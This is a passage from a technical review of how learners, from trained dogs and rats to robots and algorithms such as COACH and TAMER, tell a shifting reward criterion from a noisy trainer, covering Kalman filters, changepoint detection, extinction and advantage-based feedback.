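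Robots that learn from physical corrections raise a similar issue. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied people who push a robot arm to change how it carries a cup. Suppose a woman pushes the arm away because it is too close to her body, but the robot only has a measure of how far the cup is from the table. If the push also lowers the cup, an ordinary learner concludes that she wants it nearer the table. To avoid this, the robot estimates how well the push fits the goals it can represent:

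$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\left(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u_H^*\|^2\right)}.$$

Here $u_H$ is the actual push, $u_H^*$ is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the things the robot measures, and $k$ is the number of dimensions in which a person can push. Someone who wanted the cup lower would push roughly straight down, so the two pushes would be similar and $\hat{\beta}$ would be large. A sideways push gives a small $\hat{\beta}$, so the robot hardly changes its estimate of what the person wants.

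In a study with 12 people, when participants corrected something the robots could not measure, the cautious robot ended up closer to the motion they wanted than a robot that learned fully from every push. When participants corrected something the robots could measure, the two did equally well.

$\hat{\beta}$ plays much the same role as $C$, and a value of zero describes a person who acts at random. If a dog learned this way and could represent only fixed standards, none of them would explain 40 rewards followed by a run of misses. The dog would trust the trainer less and keep believing that a half-turn is right. Bobu and colleagues did not test this, because the robot in their study lacked a measure of something people cared about, and nobody raised a criterion. Caution suits their problem, since a robot that learns from a push it can't explain is likely to learn something false, but during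 shaping it helps preserve the habit that the trainer is trying to change.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that none of the goals the robot can represent explains what the person is doing. They concede that a robot can still mistake a gap in its model for slight noise if one of its goals happens to explain the input fairly well. Yamagata and colleagues also suggest that whoever runs the system should check both the trainer and the task design when a reliability score is low. This is better than automatically discounting the trainer's labels, because a low score can't show whether the trainer or the task design is at fault.

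### When the misreading happens, and when it does no harm

The misreading occurs when three conditions hold together:

- The trainer judges the same behaviour under both the old criterion and the new one.
- The learner pools those judgments over time.
- The learner's model has no variable for when a judgment was made, or for how well the learner was performing at that point.

Without the first condition, the record contains no contradiction. Without the second, the old judgments drop out. Without the third, the learner can represent the idea that half-turns earned food when it was a beginner and don't any more. (Methods that read feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour take this last route.)

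Whether two actions count as the same behaviour depends on how finely the learner divides up its actions. If it treats every turn between 90 and 270 degrees as the same behaviour, the feedback will look contradictory even if the dog never repeats a turn exactly.

Ji and Chen's work with live ratings provides some evidence that pooling real people's ratings over time makes learning worse. Policies were noticeably worse when Ji and Chen compared clips from any two moments, instead of only within short windows. They also found that people had often rated nearly identical clips very differently when the clips were at least 100 time steps apart. Independent random errors would not easily explain the first result, since they should be as common within a window as between windows. But a rater who gradually became grumpier, without asking for anything new, would produce both results. Ji and Chen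 tested the two ways of comparing clips only on the 15 raters, out of 50, who had scored highest on cognitive tests.

Small steps make contradictions rarer. In the earlier example, the dog's turns average 90 degrees with a standard deviation of 30. If the trainer raises the criterion from 90 to 96 degrees, only the turns between those angles, about 8% of the total, change from rewarded to unrewarded. A jump to 120 degrees affects 34%. However, small steps help only if the learner's behavior changes as the criterion rises. If the dog's turns never got larger, five steps of 6 degrees would leave as many turns unrewarded as the single jump.

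Fast forgetting also limits the harm, as the constant-step learner shows. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another form of forgetting, in which a program stores a trainer's advice but becomes less likely to follow it over time. Bad advice eventually loses its influence, and so would advice the trainer has outgrown, but good advice fades just as quickly.

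Griffith and colleagues found that gradually reducing the influence of feedback can slow learning when the trainer's standard is fixed. They compared Advise with three methods that reduce it this way. In an enlarged version of the video game Frogger, with labels for over 33,000 situations, those three methods learned about as slowly as a program with no feedback, while Advise still learned faster. The researchers attributed the slow learning to settings that suited a smaller version of the game, and thought that giving feedback more influence and reducing it more slowly would have helped. A designer who sets the rate of reduction in advance therefore has to guess how long the feedback will stay useful.

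The misreading also does no harm, for a while, if the learner has already mostly stopped the old behaviour. Suppose the dog makes 50 turns after the trainer raises the criterion to a three-quarter turn, and only four of them are half-turns. An averaging learner will still estimate the chance of a reward for a half-turn at 0.89, which is far too high. But it estimates the chance for a three-quarter turn at 0.98, so it still chooses the three-quarter turn.

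The error matters when the trainer raises the criterion again, to a full circle. After five unrewarded three-quarter turns, the estimate for that action falls below 0.89, and the learner goes back to half-turns. When those fail too, it alternates between the two. Unless something else prompts it to explore, it will make about 80 unrewarded turns before the untried full circle looks as promising as either.

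## Telling a moved criterion from a noisy trainer

The learner could avoid most of those 80 wasted turns by recognizing that the trainer's rule had changed. This is hard because a changed rule and a careless trainer look alike at first, since both produce feedback the learner did not expect.

Suppose the trainer scores each half-turn out of 100 instead of giving or withholding food. The first three scores are 70, 72 and 69, and the fourth is 40. The dog should ignore the 40 if the trainer was distracted, but ignore the first three scores if the trainer has become stricter. The 40 is equally surprising in both cases, and the dog can only tell which happened from later scores. The next two might be 71 and 68 if the trainer was distracted, or 42 and 39 if the trainer has become stricter.

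The distraction is an example of noise. Volatility is how fast or how often the rule itself changes. Let $s$ be the variance of the noise in one score, and suppose the trainer's standard also drifts between one score and the next by a random amount with variance $v$. The difference between two scores given $k$ attempts apart then has variance

$$kv + 2s.$$

Changes in the trainer's standard add up over time, while noise does not. With $v = 1$ and $s = 4$, the difference between two scores has variance 9 if they are neighbours and 28 if they are 20 attempts apart. A slightly noisier trainer whose standard never moved ($v = 0$, $s = 4.5$) would give 9 in both cases. Distinguishing these two trainers therefore requires comparing more distant scores.

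*A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* (Piray and Daw, 2021) makes the same point using autocorrelation, which measures how closely each outcome resembles the one before it. Noise and volatility both make outcomes more variable, but volatility raises the autocorrelation and noise lowers it.

### How far to move after a surprise

The Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking a quantity that drifts while noise obscures it. If the drift and the noise both follow bell curves and the learner knows $v$ and $s$, no other method does better on average. The learner keeps an estimate $\mu$ of the trainer's current standard, along with a variance $w$ that measures its uncertainty about that estimate. (In the percentile formula, $w$ meant the chance of a reward.) When new feedback $h$ arrives, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

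$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \alpha\,(h - \mu), \qquad \alpha = \frac{w+v}{w+v+s}.$$

The fraction $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The sum $w + v$ is the learner's uncertainty about the standard just before the new score: what was left over from last time, plus whatever may have changed since. Dividing by $w + v + s$ gives the share of the total uncertainty that comes from the standard and not from noise. With no noise at all, $\alpha$ is 1 and the learner simply adopts the latest score. Each score also reduces the uncertainty, to

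$$w_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)(w+v).$$

If $v = 1$, $s = 4$ and the learner begins with a very vague idea of the standard ($w = 100$), its learning rate for the first four scores is 0.96, 0.55, 0.44 and 0.41. The rate levels off near 0.39 because each attempt brings new uncertainty about what the trainer now wants.

If $v$ is fixed at 0, the rate starts at the same value but keeps shrinking, to 0.49, 0.33 and 0.25, and to about 0.01 by the hundredth score, which makes this the averaging learner again. If the scores drop from 70 to 40 after 100 attempts, five scores of 40 lower its estimate only to about 68.6, while the learner with $v = 1$ gets to about 42.5.

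The constant-step learner is also a Kalman filter, with a learning rate that has already settled. Its step of 0.1 is right for a trainer whose noise variance is 90 times the variance of the drift between attempts. The step is too large if that ratio is higher and too small if it is lower.

A real learner has to estimate $v$ and $s$ from the same feedback. Piray and Daw tested whether this is possible by simulating four environments, with $v$ at 0.5 or 1.5 and $s$ at 1 or 3. A Kalman filter that knew the true values would settle at these learning rates:

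| | Low noise ($s = 1$) | High noise ($s = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow change ($v = 0.5$) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Fast change ($v = 1.5$) | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Feedback is least surprising in the top left of the table and most surprising in the bottom right, but the best learning rate is the same in both. A learner therefore can't choose its rate from the amount of surprise alone and has to work out where the surprise comes from. Piray and Daw's model does this by running Kalman filters for many combinations of $v$ and $s$ at once and giving more weight to the combinations that predict the outcomes well. Averaged over 10,000 simulations, its estimates tracked the true values in all four environments.

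### Learners that recognize only one source of surprise

Piray and Daw then removed one half of the model at a time. A learner that treats volatility as small and constant attributes every surprise to noise. When the rule starts to change faster, it raises its noise estimate and lowers its learning rate, although it should learn faster. A learner that treats noise as small and constant makes the reverse mistake and learns faster when the feedback becomes noisier.

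A learner that doesn't account for volatility mistakes the changes in feedback during shaping for noise. The more often the trainer raises the criterion, the less the learner adjusts to the feedback.

Something similar seems to happen in rats with damage to part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning from reward and threat. In experiments that Piray and Daw reanalysed, rats learned that a light preceded a tone and sometimes food, and for some of them the pattern then shifted. Healthy rats learned faster after the shift, but rats with the damage learned more slowly than damaged rats whose pattern had stayed the same. If the damage had only weakened the response to change, the two damaged groups should have performed alike. The reversal suggests that the damaged rats treated the change as noise, although the model can reproduce this result without rats' brains working the same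 way.

In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) looked for the same errors in healthy and less healthy members of the public. In their main task, 2,532 people moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird wandered, which made the task volatile, and wind blew the bags off course, which made it noisy. Participants knew about the bird and the wind, but not how strong either was in each of the four blocks. Fang and Piray measured the learning rate as how far a person moved the bucket toward the latest bag before the next drop, as a share of the distance between them.

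On average, people adjusted correctly, learning faster when the bird wandered more and slower when the wind was stronger. But 315 of them, about one in eight, learned more slowly when the bird wandered more. Fang and Piray call this group volatility-blind. Another 349 learned faster in stronger wind, and 526 responded clearly and correctly to both. About half fitted none of these groups.

Some people were probably put in a group by chance, because Fang and Piray sorted them by the same pattern that defines each group, and each condition had only one block. Better evidence that the groups are real comes from questionnaires that weren't used in the sorting. The volatility-blind group scored higher on a measure made up largely of gambling problems, while the group that mistook noise for change scored higher on anxiety and depression. The differences were small, but they fit the idea of a gambler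 who explains away a losing streak as bad luck.

Mistaking noise for change may be just as common. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, had 70 people choose repeatedly between two shapes that brought wins and losses of up to £1. In volatile blocks, the average amount jumped every 9 to 15 trials, while in noisy blocks individual amounts varied widely around their average. Both produced a similar range of amounts, so people could tell them apart only by the order of the amounts.

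The participants learned faster in volatile blocks, as they should, but they didn't reliably slow down in noisy ones. When the averages were stable, they even learned faster with more noise. To explain this, Pulcu and Browning took a model that estimates both volatility and noise well and made its estimates coarser until its choices resembled each participant's. The resulting model often classified noisy periods as volatile. Its close match to the participants' choices is weak evidence because it was fitted to those choices, but it also helped to predict their pupil size, which wasn't used in the fitting.

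Earlier studies had found that people learn more slowly from noisy feedback. Pulcu and Browning point out that in those studies the noise was either displayed on the screen or much smaller than the changes. In one study, the noise had a standard deviation of 5 or 10, while the average change was 100. When changes are that much larger than the noise, a person can recognize one by its size.

A dog learning to circle has no such help, because it gets no food whether the trainer fumbles the treat or raises the criterion. In *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, McCoy and Lawson (2025) gave this kind of all-or-nothing feedback to groups of 80 and 160 people, who looked for a coin under one of two cups. The better cup switched three or seven times in 135 trials. People learned faster when it switched more often, but only if the feedback was fairly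 reliable. In the first experiment, they also switched cups after a failure more often when the feedback was noisier, which suggests that they mistook bad luck for a change. However, they also stayed less often with a cup where they had just found the coin, so they may have been choosing more at random.

Making a stationary learner treat every surprise as a change in the criterion would be a mistake. A dog that learned this way would give up a correct half-turn the first time the trainer dropped the food.

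### Counting failures in a row

The Kalman filter assumes that the standard drifts a little all the time. A trainer who suddenly stops rewarding half-turns better fits a change-point model, in which the rule stays the same for a while and then jumps. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) describes a general method for this case. The learner tracks the run length, which is the number of trials since the last change. On each trial the run length either grows by one or drops to zero, and the hazard rate is the probability that it drops. In the simplest version the hazard rate is constant, so a learner that expects a change every 50 trials on average uses a rate of 2%. The rate can also depend on the run length, which would suit a trainer who raises the criterion on a timetable.

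A simplified version shows how quickly a learner can detect a change. Suppose the dog knows that half-turns have earned food with probability $q$, that there is a 2% chance of a change before each attempt, and that after a change a half-turn earns food only 5% of the time. Let $O_n$ be the odds that the rule has changed after $n$ failures in a row, starting from $O_0 = 0$. Then

$$O_n = \frac{O_{n-1} + 0.02}{0.98} \times \frac{0.95}{1-q}.$$

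The first factor allows for the possibility that the rule has changed since the last attempt. The second is the probability of a failure under the new rule, 95%, divided by its probability under the old one. If the trainer used to feed 95% of half-turns, each failure multiplies the odds of a change by 19. The probability that the rule has changed is about 28% after one failure and about 89% after two. The dog should therefore try one more half-turn after the first failure and start looking for something else after the second.

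A trainer who makes mistakes 5% of the time will miss both half-turns in a given pair only once in 400, whereas the rule changes about once in 50 attempts. A rule change is therefore the more likely explanation for two failures in a row. If the attempt after the first failure earns food, the probability of a change falls back to about 2%.

With less reliable rewards, the same failures are much weaker evidence:

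| Half-turns rewarded before | Probability of a change after one failure | After two | After five | First above 50% | Rewards missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28% | 89% | over 99% | 2nd failure | 1.9 |
| 80% | 9% | 36% | 99% | 3rd failure | 2.4 |
| 50% | 4% | 10% | 52% | 5th failure | 2.5 |
| 10% | 2% | 4% | 11% | 21st failure | 2.1 |

If the trainer used to reward half of the dog's half-turns, the probability of a change doesn't pass 50% until the fifth failure. It reaches 89% after eight failures, compared with two for a reliable trainer. The last column gives the number of rewards the dog would have expected by then under the old rule, which is about two in every row.

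The result also depends on how often the learner expects changes. If it expects one every 1,000 attempts instead of every 50, the dog with the reliable trainer needs three failures instead of two, and the dog that used to earn food half of the time needs ten instead of five. A stationary learner assumes a hazard rate of zero, so it can't detect a change because the odds of one stay at zero after any number of failures.

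Some shaping produces no clean jump in the criterion for a detector to find. Under a percentile schedule, the criterion rises gradually as the dog improves and fluctuates as old attempts drop out of the record. While it is close to 180 degrees, a half-turn earns food on some attempts and not on others. Until half-turns stop earning food altogether, the trainer looks unreliable even though the schedule is working as intended.

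### Extinction after unreliable rewards

Psychologists have known the pattern in the table since the 1940s as the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. After rewards stop, an animal that earned them only some of the time usually keeps responding longer than one that earned them every time.

The effect is hard to explain if each reward strengthens a habit and each failure weakens it, because an animal that has already met many failures should then have a weaker habit and give it up sooner. Gallistel (2012), in *Extinction from a rationalist perspective*, explains the effect as a problem of detection. If food followed a signal only occasionally, the animal needs more signals without food to notice that the food has stopped.

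The size of the effect supports this. In experiments with pigeons, the number of unrewarded trials before the birds stopped responding rose in proportion to the number of trials per reward. For example, Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, says that extinction after reward on one trial in ten takes ten times as many unrewarded trials as extinction after reward on every trial. The birds therefore stopped after missing roughly the same number of expected rewards, as in the last column of the table.

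Gallistel derived this proportion from a fuller calculation than the one above, in which the animal doesn't know the reward rate before or after the change. The animal compares a description of its history that has a single reward rate with one that has an earlier rate, a later rate and a moment of change. The second can always fit at least as well, because even a random series has lucky and unlucky stretches. The calculation corrects for this by spreading the second description's initial probability over many more possibilities, so the animal favours it only when it fits the data clearly better. The derived curve bends slightly the other way from the pigeons' and does not explain why they needed so many missed rewards in total, but the rough proportion holds under different assumptions about how common changes are.

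*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* draws a further conclusion from the same idea. If intermittent rewards make training and extinction harder to tell apart, the animal may treat the two periods as one situation. Its old response should then be less likely to return than if it had treated them as separate.

How long an animal keeps responding is an imperfect measure of what it has noticed. Gallistel describes an unpublished experiment in which mice learned that a lever slid out ten seconds before a food pellet arrived. When the pellets stopped, the mice soon gave up poking their noses into the food hopper, but many kept pressing the lever for far longer. They had evidently noticed that the food was gone, and Gallistel suggests they were pressing to check whether it had come back. Both kinds of response lasted longer after intermittent food, so the main finding still holds.

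The effect also doesn't hold for every species. *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* reports that toads that found water at the end of a runway every time took longer to stop running there than toads that found it only sometimes. Toads behave much more as the habit theory predicts.

Piray and Daw's model reproduces the usual effect because irregular rewards during training raise its estimate of the noise, which lowers its learning rate when the rewards stop. It also explains an experiment that seems to show the opposite. Rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock, and the shock then became stronger. Rats that had a few trials with no shock just before the increase learned about the stronger shock faster than the others. Their surprises came all at once after a long stable period, so the model attributes them to a change, whereas intermittent rewards produce surprises throughout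 training, which it attributes to noise.

### How quickly rats notice, and what to do with old evidence

Animals can detect a change very quickly under favourable conditions. In *The rat approximates an ideal detector of changes in rates of reward*, Gallistel et al. (2001) gave rats two levers that delivered pleasant electrical stimulation to the brain at random intervals. One lever could deliver it nine times as often as the other, three times as often, or equally often. The experimenters changed this ratio without warning in the middle of each two-hour session.

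The two levers together always delivered about 9.4 rewards a minute, so a rat couldn't detect the change from its total reward rate and had to notice which lever the rewards came from. A percentile schedule hides a rising criterion in much the same way. In *Deconstructing the Law of Effect*, Gallistel reports that across more than 100 of these changes, rats often switched from one stable division of their time to another within five rounds of visiting both levers, and sometimes within one. An averaging learner would have moved gradually through the divisions in between.

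Gallistel and colleagues compared the rats with a statistical detector that received the same rewards. The rats usually changed their behaviour while the detector still gave a fairly low probability that a change had occurred. Gallistel concludes that the rats could not have done better with "real-time advice from a professional statistician". That is fast, but an animal that acts on such weak evidence should also react to some lucky streaks. The comparison measures how soon the rats responded to real changes, not how often they responded when nothing had changed.

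The rats were also accustomed to change. After the ratio had stayed the same for many sessions, they adjusted slowly when it moved. A learner that estimates the hazard rate from experience should do the same. A trainer who keeps the same criterion for a very long time therefore makes the next change harder to recognize, even if every reward was correct.

Gallistel's proposed method detects a change from a running total of rewards. The total, plotted against time, rises at a steady slope while the reward rate is constant and bends when the rate changes. To find the bend, the learner draws a straight line from the start of the record to the present and looks for the point where the running total is furthest from the line. It then calculates how unlikely the number of rewards since that point would be if the rate had never changed. If the number is improbable enough, the learner concludes that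 the rate changed and estimates the new rate only from the record since the bend.

For the dog that had 40 rewarded half-turns and then a run of misses, the bend is at the 40th half-turn. The new estimate uses only the misses, so the earlier rewards no longer raise it. In Gallistel's 2025 account, the animal stops averaging across the two periods but still remembers the earlier one and records the change as an event.

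Touretzky and Saksida tried to give a machine learner some ability to handle changes in what earns a reward. In simulation, their Skinnerbot model learned a memory task often used with rats and monkeys, in which the animal sees a sample, waits, and then must choose the option that matches it. The model learned the task in stages similar to those seen in animals. The researchers also used the model to train a physical robot.

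A learner that counts successes could follow Gallistel's method by resetting its counts whenever it detects a change. This would solve the dog's most obvious problem. The averaging learner needed 40 misses before its estimate for a half-turn fell to one half. A learner that resets returns to one half as soon as it detects the change, and one more miss lowers the estimate to one third.

But a false alarm makes the learner discard good evidence. Suppose the learner resets whenever a change becomes more likely than not. With the trainer who rewards 95% of half-turns, two failures in a row trigger a reset, and this happens by chance about once in 420 attempts. With the trainer who rewards half of them, it takes about five failures in a row, which happens by chance roughly once in 60 attempts. Since real changes come about once in 50 attempts, nearly half of the resets with this second trainer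 would be mistakes. The learner could wait for stronger evidence, but then it would waste more attempts after every real change.

### A change without a reason

Even when the dog correctly detects that the criterion has moved, it learns little about what to do next. A long enough run of unrewarded half-turns rules out a trainer who is making random errors, but it doesn't distinguish among a trainer whose standard has drifted, one who now wants a bow, and one who is shaping.

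The distinction matters for the dog's next action. The 40 old rewards are a useful clue if the trainer is shaping a larger turn, but a misleading one if the trainer now wants a bow. A learner that resets its counts treats both cases alike, because it returns a larger turn, a bow and a sit to the same untested value. A learner that keeps the old record still has to decide whether the half-turns are the start of the right behaviour or a goal the trainer has dropped. A more sensitive detector wouldn't help it decide, because all three trainers can produce the same record of half-turns.

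## Reading feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour

A record of half-turns and rewards omits how well the dog was turning at the time. Half-turns earned food when the dog usually managed only quarter-turns, and stopped earning it after half-turns had become routine. A trainer who feeds the dog for any turn better than its usual one would produce this record without changing the rule or making a mistake.

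On this reading, a reward means "better than you usually do". The 40 rewards and the later misses are consistent because they compare the same turn with two different levels of performance. Machine-learning researchers call this policy-dependent feedback, meaning that the feedback on an action varies with how the learner has been behaving. A percentile schedule produces such feedback by design, but it takes an experiment to find out whether people give it without being told to.

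### The virtual-dog experiment

Several early studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. This would make sense if they were comparing the learner with its past behaviour, but they may just have been getting tired. For *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues designed a test that rules out tiredness. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares.

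A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares. An "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided them. The experimenters told each participant which kind of dog they had and showed them examples of all three routes. After every step, the participant rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50. The slider's labels included scolding and a mild electric shock on the negative side, "Do Nothing" at zero, and praise and treats on the positive side.

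Each participant watched three walks. The experimenters had programmed every step in advance, so the feedback had no effect on the dog. In the first two walks, one group saw bad behaviour, another saw alright behaviour and the third saw good behaviour. In the last walk, every dog took the same alright route. The table shows how people rated the first step of that route.

| First two walks | Change in the last walk | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
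|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Improving | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | Steady | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | Degrading | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to approve of the step if the dog had previously done worse, and disapprove otherwise. The improving group differed reliably from the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. All three groups had watched the same number of walks, so tiredness can't explain the difference.

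The experiment shows that a dog's history affects its ratings, but it doesn't show that people rate only improvement. If they did, the steady group should have given ratings near zero, since their dog's behaviour didn't change, and the degrading group should have given the lowest ratings. Instead, the steady group's average rating was the lowest and clearly below zero.

People may combine a comparison with a fixed judgment. The detour was slow, and the instructions asked for speed, so participants may have marked it down whatever the dog had done before. This would explain the negative ratings in the steady group, though the degrading group's ratings should still have been lower. Participants may also have been frustrated to see the steady dog make the same detour again after they had scolded it twice. The labels may have mattered too, because people told that their dog was bad may have expected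 less of it. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose a precise form for the comparison, called the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is an action and $\pi$ is the learner's current policy. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how well the learner can expect to do at the task if it takes action $a$ now and then follows $\pi$. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is how well it can expect to do if it follows $\pi$ from $s$ onward, so it is the average of the $Q$ values in $s$, weighted by how often the learner chooses each action. An action with a positive advantage is better than the learner's average.

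Suppose the dog can make a quarter-turn, a half-turn or a full circle, worth 2, 5 and 10 to the trainer. Each attempt ends after one action, so these values are also the $Q$ values, and they stay the same as the dog improves.

| Stage | How often it makes a quarter-turn, half-turn, full circle | $V$ | Advantage of a quarter-turn | Of a half-turn | Of a full circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 90%, 10%, 0% | 2.3 | −0.3 | +2.7 | +7.7 |
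| Intermediate | 10%, 80%, 10% | 5.2 | −3.2 | −0.2 | +4.8 |
| Expert | 0%, 10%, 90% | 9.5 | −7.5 | −4.5 | +0.5 |

A trainer whose feedback equals the advantage praises a beginner dog for a half-turn, barely reacts once half-turns are routine, and criticizes an expert dog for one. The half-turn is always worth 5, but the feedback turns from positive to negative when the dog's average passes 5. The criterion therefore rises as the dog improves, even if the trainer never decides to raise it. An earlier version of *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* derives the same reversal for the middle action of any three that differ in value.

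The advantage also fits what behaviour analysts teach trainers, which is to praise a good action less as it becomes a habit, match the strength of feedback to the size of the improvement, and reward a flawed action only while it is still an improvement. In the table, praise for a full circle falls from 7.7 to 0.5. It would reach zero for a perfect learner, which would always make full circles.

This feedback averages zero at every stage. The beginner, for example, gets −0.3 for nine turns out of ten and +2.7 for the other one. The total amount of praise therefore doesn't show how much the learner has progressed, just as the reward rate doesn't under a percentile schedule.

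Stored praise can even be misleading. Suppose a learner received +2.7 for half-turns early in training, but now makes mostly full circles and gets +0.5 for them. If it chooses the action with the higher stored score, it will go back to half-turns. The full circle has the highest advantage at any one moment, and the error comes from comparing scores given at different moments.

### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm that treats feedback as an advantage. In an ordinary actor-critic system, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. The critic's output is an estimate of the advantage, so COACH replaces the critic with the trainer's feedback.

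The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, $\theta$. After taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and receiving feedback $f$, the learner changes them by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(s,a)$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that most increases the probability of the action just taken, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback changes nothing. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ keeps common actions from having too much influence just because the learner takes them more often.

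The argument for convergence relies on a theorem from 1999, which states that the slope of the learner's overall performance is

$$\nabla_{\theta}\,\rho = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(s,a)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $\rho$ is performance and $d(s)$ is how often the learner is in situation $s$, with later visits counting for less. The learner takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(s,a)$, which cancels the division in the update rule. If the feedback equals $Q$, the average update therefore follows this slope uphill.

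Subtracting $V$ from the feedback does not change the average policy update. The probabilities of all actions must add up to one, so raising some lowers others by the same total, and any quantity that is the same for every action in a situation cancels out. Feedback equal to the advantage also improves the policy on average. With suitable step sizes, the policy settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it, though a very different policy might still be better.

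COACH retains earlier feedback only through its effect on the policy. It stores no estimate of what a half-turn is worth, so criticism of a half-turn has no earlier estimate to contradict.

COACH can still be slow to abandon a heavily trained habit. Suppose the dog can make either a half-turn or a larger turn, and the trainer responds only with +1 or −1. After 40 approvals of half-turns in a row, COACH needs about 40 disapprovals before the two turns are equally likely again, much like the averaging learner. Unlike that learner, it chooses at random according to its policy, so it will sometimes try the larger turn before then. But the trainer's behaviour helps more. Someone who gives advantage feedback stops praising half-turns once they are routine, so the habit never becomes as strong.

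Silence is also a difficulty for COACH, as it was for Advise. MacGlashan and colleagues consider it useful that COACH ignores zero feedback, because the learner keeps its skills when the trainer stops giving feedback. But a dog that learned as COACH does and made only half-turns would keep making them, however many went unrewarded, unless it happened to make a larger turn and got food for it.

### Simulations and a robot

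MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER, which predicts the trainer's approval, and with Q-learning, which is designed to maximize total reward over time. The learner had to cross an eight-by-five grid, going around six penalty squares directly between the start and the goal. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
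|---|---|---|---|
| Task: +5 at the goal, −1 on penalty squares | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Did poorly, but learned in a version that credited earlier steps |
| Action: also +1 for each correct move | Did poorly | Learned well, slightly ahead of COACH | Learned well |
| Improvement: the exact advantage | 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

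With improvement feedback, the median TAMER run did very badly at first but nearly caught up with COACH after about ten attempts. The 29% of TAMER runs that failed reached the 1,000-step limit on all 100 attempts. Q-learning had trouble with action feedback because it could collect more approval by continuing to make correct moves than by finishing.

These results show that each algorithm needs the kind of feedback it assumes, but not which kind people give. The researchers calculated the improvement feedback exactly from the learner's policy, which no human trainer could do. They also simplified TAMER to add up the feedback for each action instead of learning to predict it, so the 29% may not apply to the full system.

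The team also trained a real robot, a TurtleBot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers gave feedback with a Nintendo Wii controller. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a pink ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined separately trained parts.

TAMER also unlearned a behaviour because of a reward. The researchers wanted the robot to stay still whenever it could see the ball, and to move forward when it could see only a cylinder. They taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added together into one large score. They then trained it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward.

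The single reward was smaller than the score TAMER had predicted for staying, so TAMER lowered that prediction until moving forward had the higher predicted score. A trainer who praises a skill less as it becomes routine could cause the same error. With COACH, any positive reward makes the rewarded action more likely. Because the researchers constructed this case, it shows that the error can happen but not how often.

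### Judging a policy from the outside

MacGlashan and colleagues concede that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner and see its policy to give exact advantage feedback. In practice, the trainer has to estimate the policy from the learner's behaviour. The convergence argument suggests some errors in this estimate are harmless. If the trainer thinks the dog's average is 4 when it is really 5, every turn gets one point too many, and the extra point cancels out on average. A fixed dislike of slow routes, like the one that may have lowered ratings of the virtual dog, also does no lasting harm if it affects every available action equally.

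Errors that change which action the trainer rates higher matter more than errors that add the same number of points to every action. In a task with several steps, the value of an action depends on what the learner will do next, so a trainer who misjudges the learner's policy may also misjudge which action is better. Points added equally to every action cancel out on average, but they still make individual updates more erratic.

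Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked what COACH does if the trainer gives a different kind of feedback. They studied the practical version of COACH, which also credits earlier actions when feedback arrives. This version has no discount factor, the number that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Suppose a learner can go left to collect 4 points now and 10 on the next step, or right to collect 10 now. Going right is better if a reward one step later counts for less than 60% of its value, but COACH will still go left if the trainer's feedback is the points for each step.

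Shah and colleagues argue that COACH should converge to a good policy under advantage feedback, but not when the trainer rewards each step by its immediate value or marks each action as right or wrong. Their argument is less convincing for right-or-wrong feedback, because a learner that always does what the trainer intended gets the most approval per step whatever the discount. They cite evidence that people don't usually give a step's immediate value as feedback. Their modified algorithm, E-COACH, adds the discount, and they prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback.

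One experiment compared E-COACH with TAMER and Q-learning on a ten-by-ten grid, with ten runs each. TAMER again had trouble with advantage feedback, but Q-learning handled it well. The evidence that advantage feedback causes problems is therefore stronger for TAMER than for Q-learning.

### Deep COACH and old feedback

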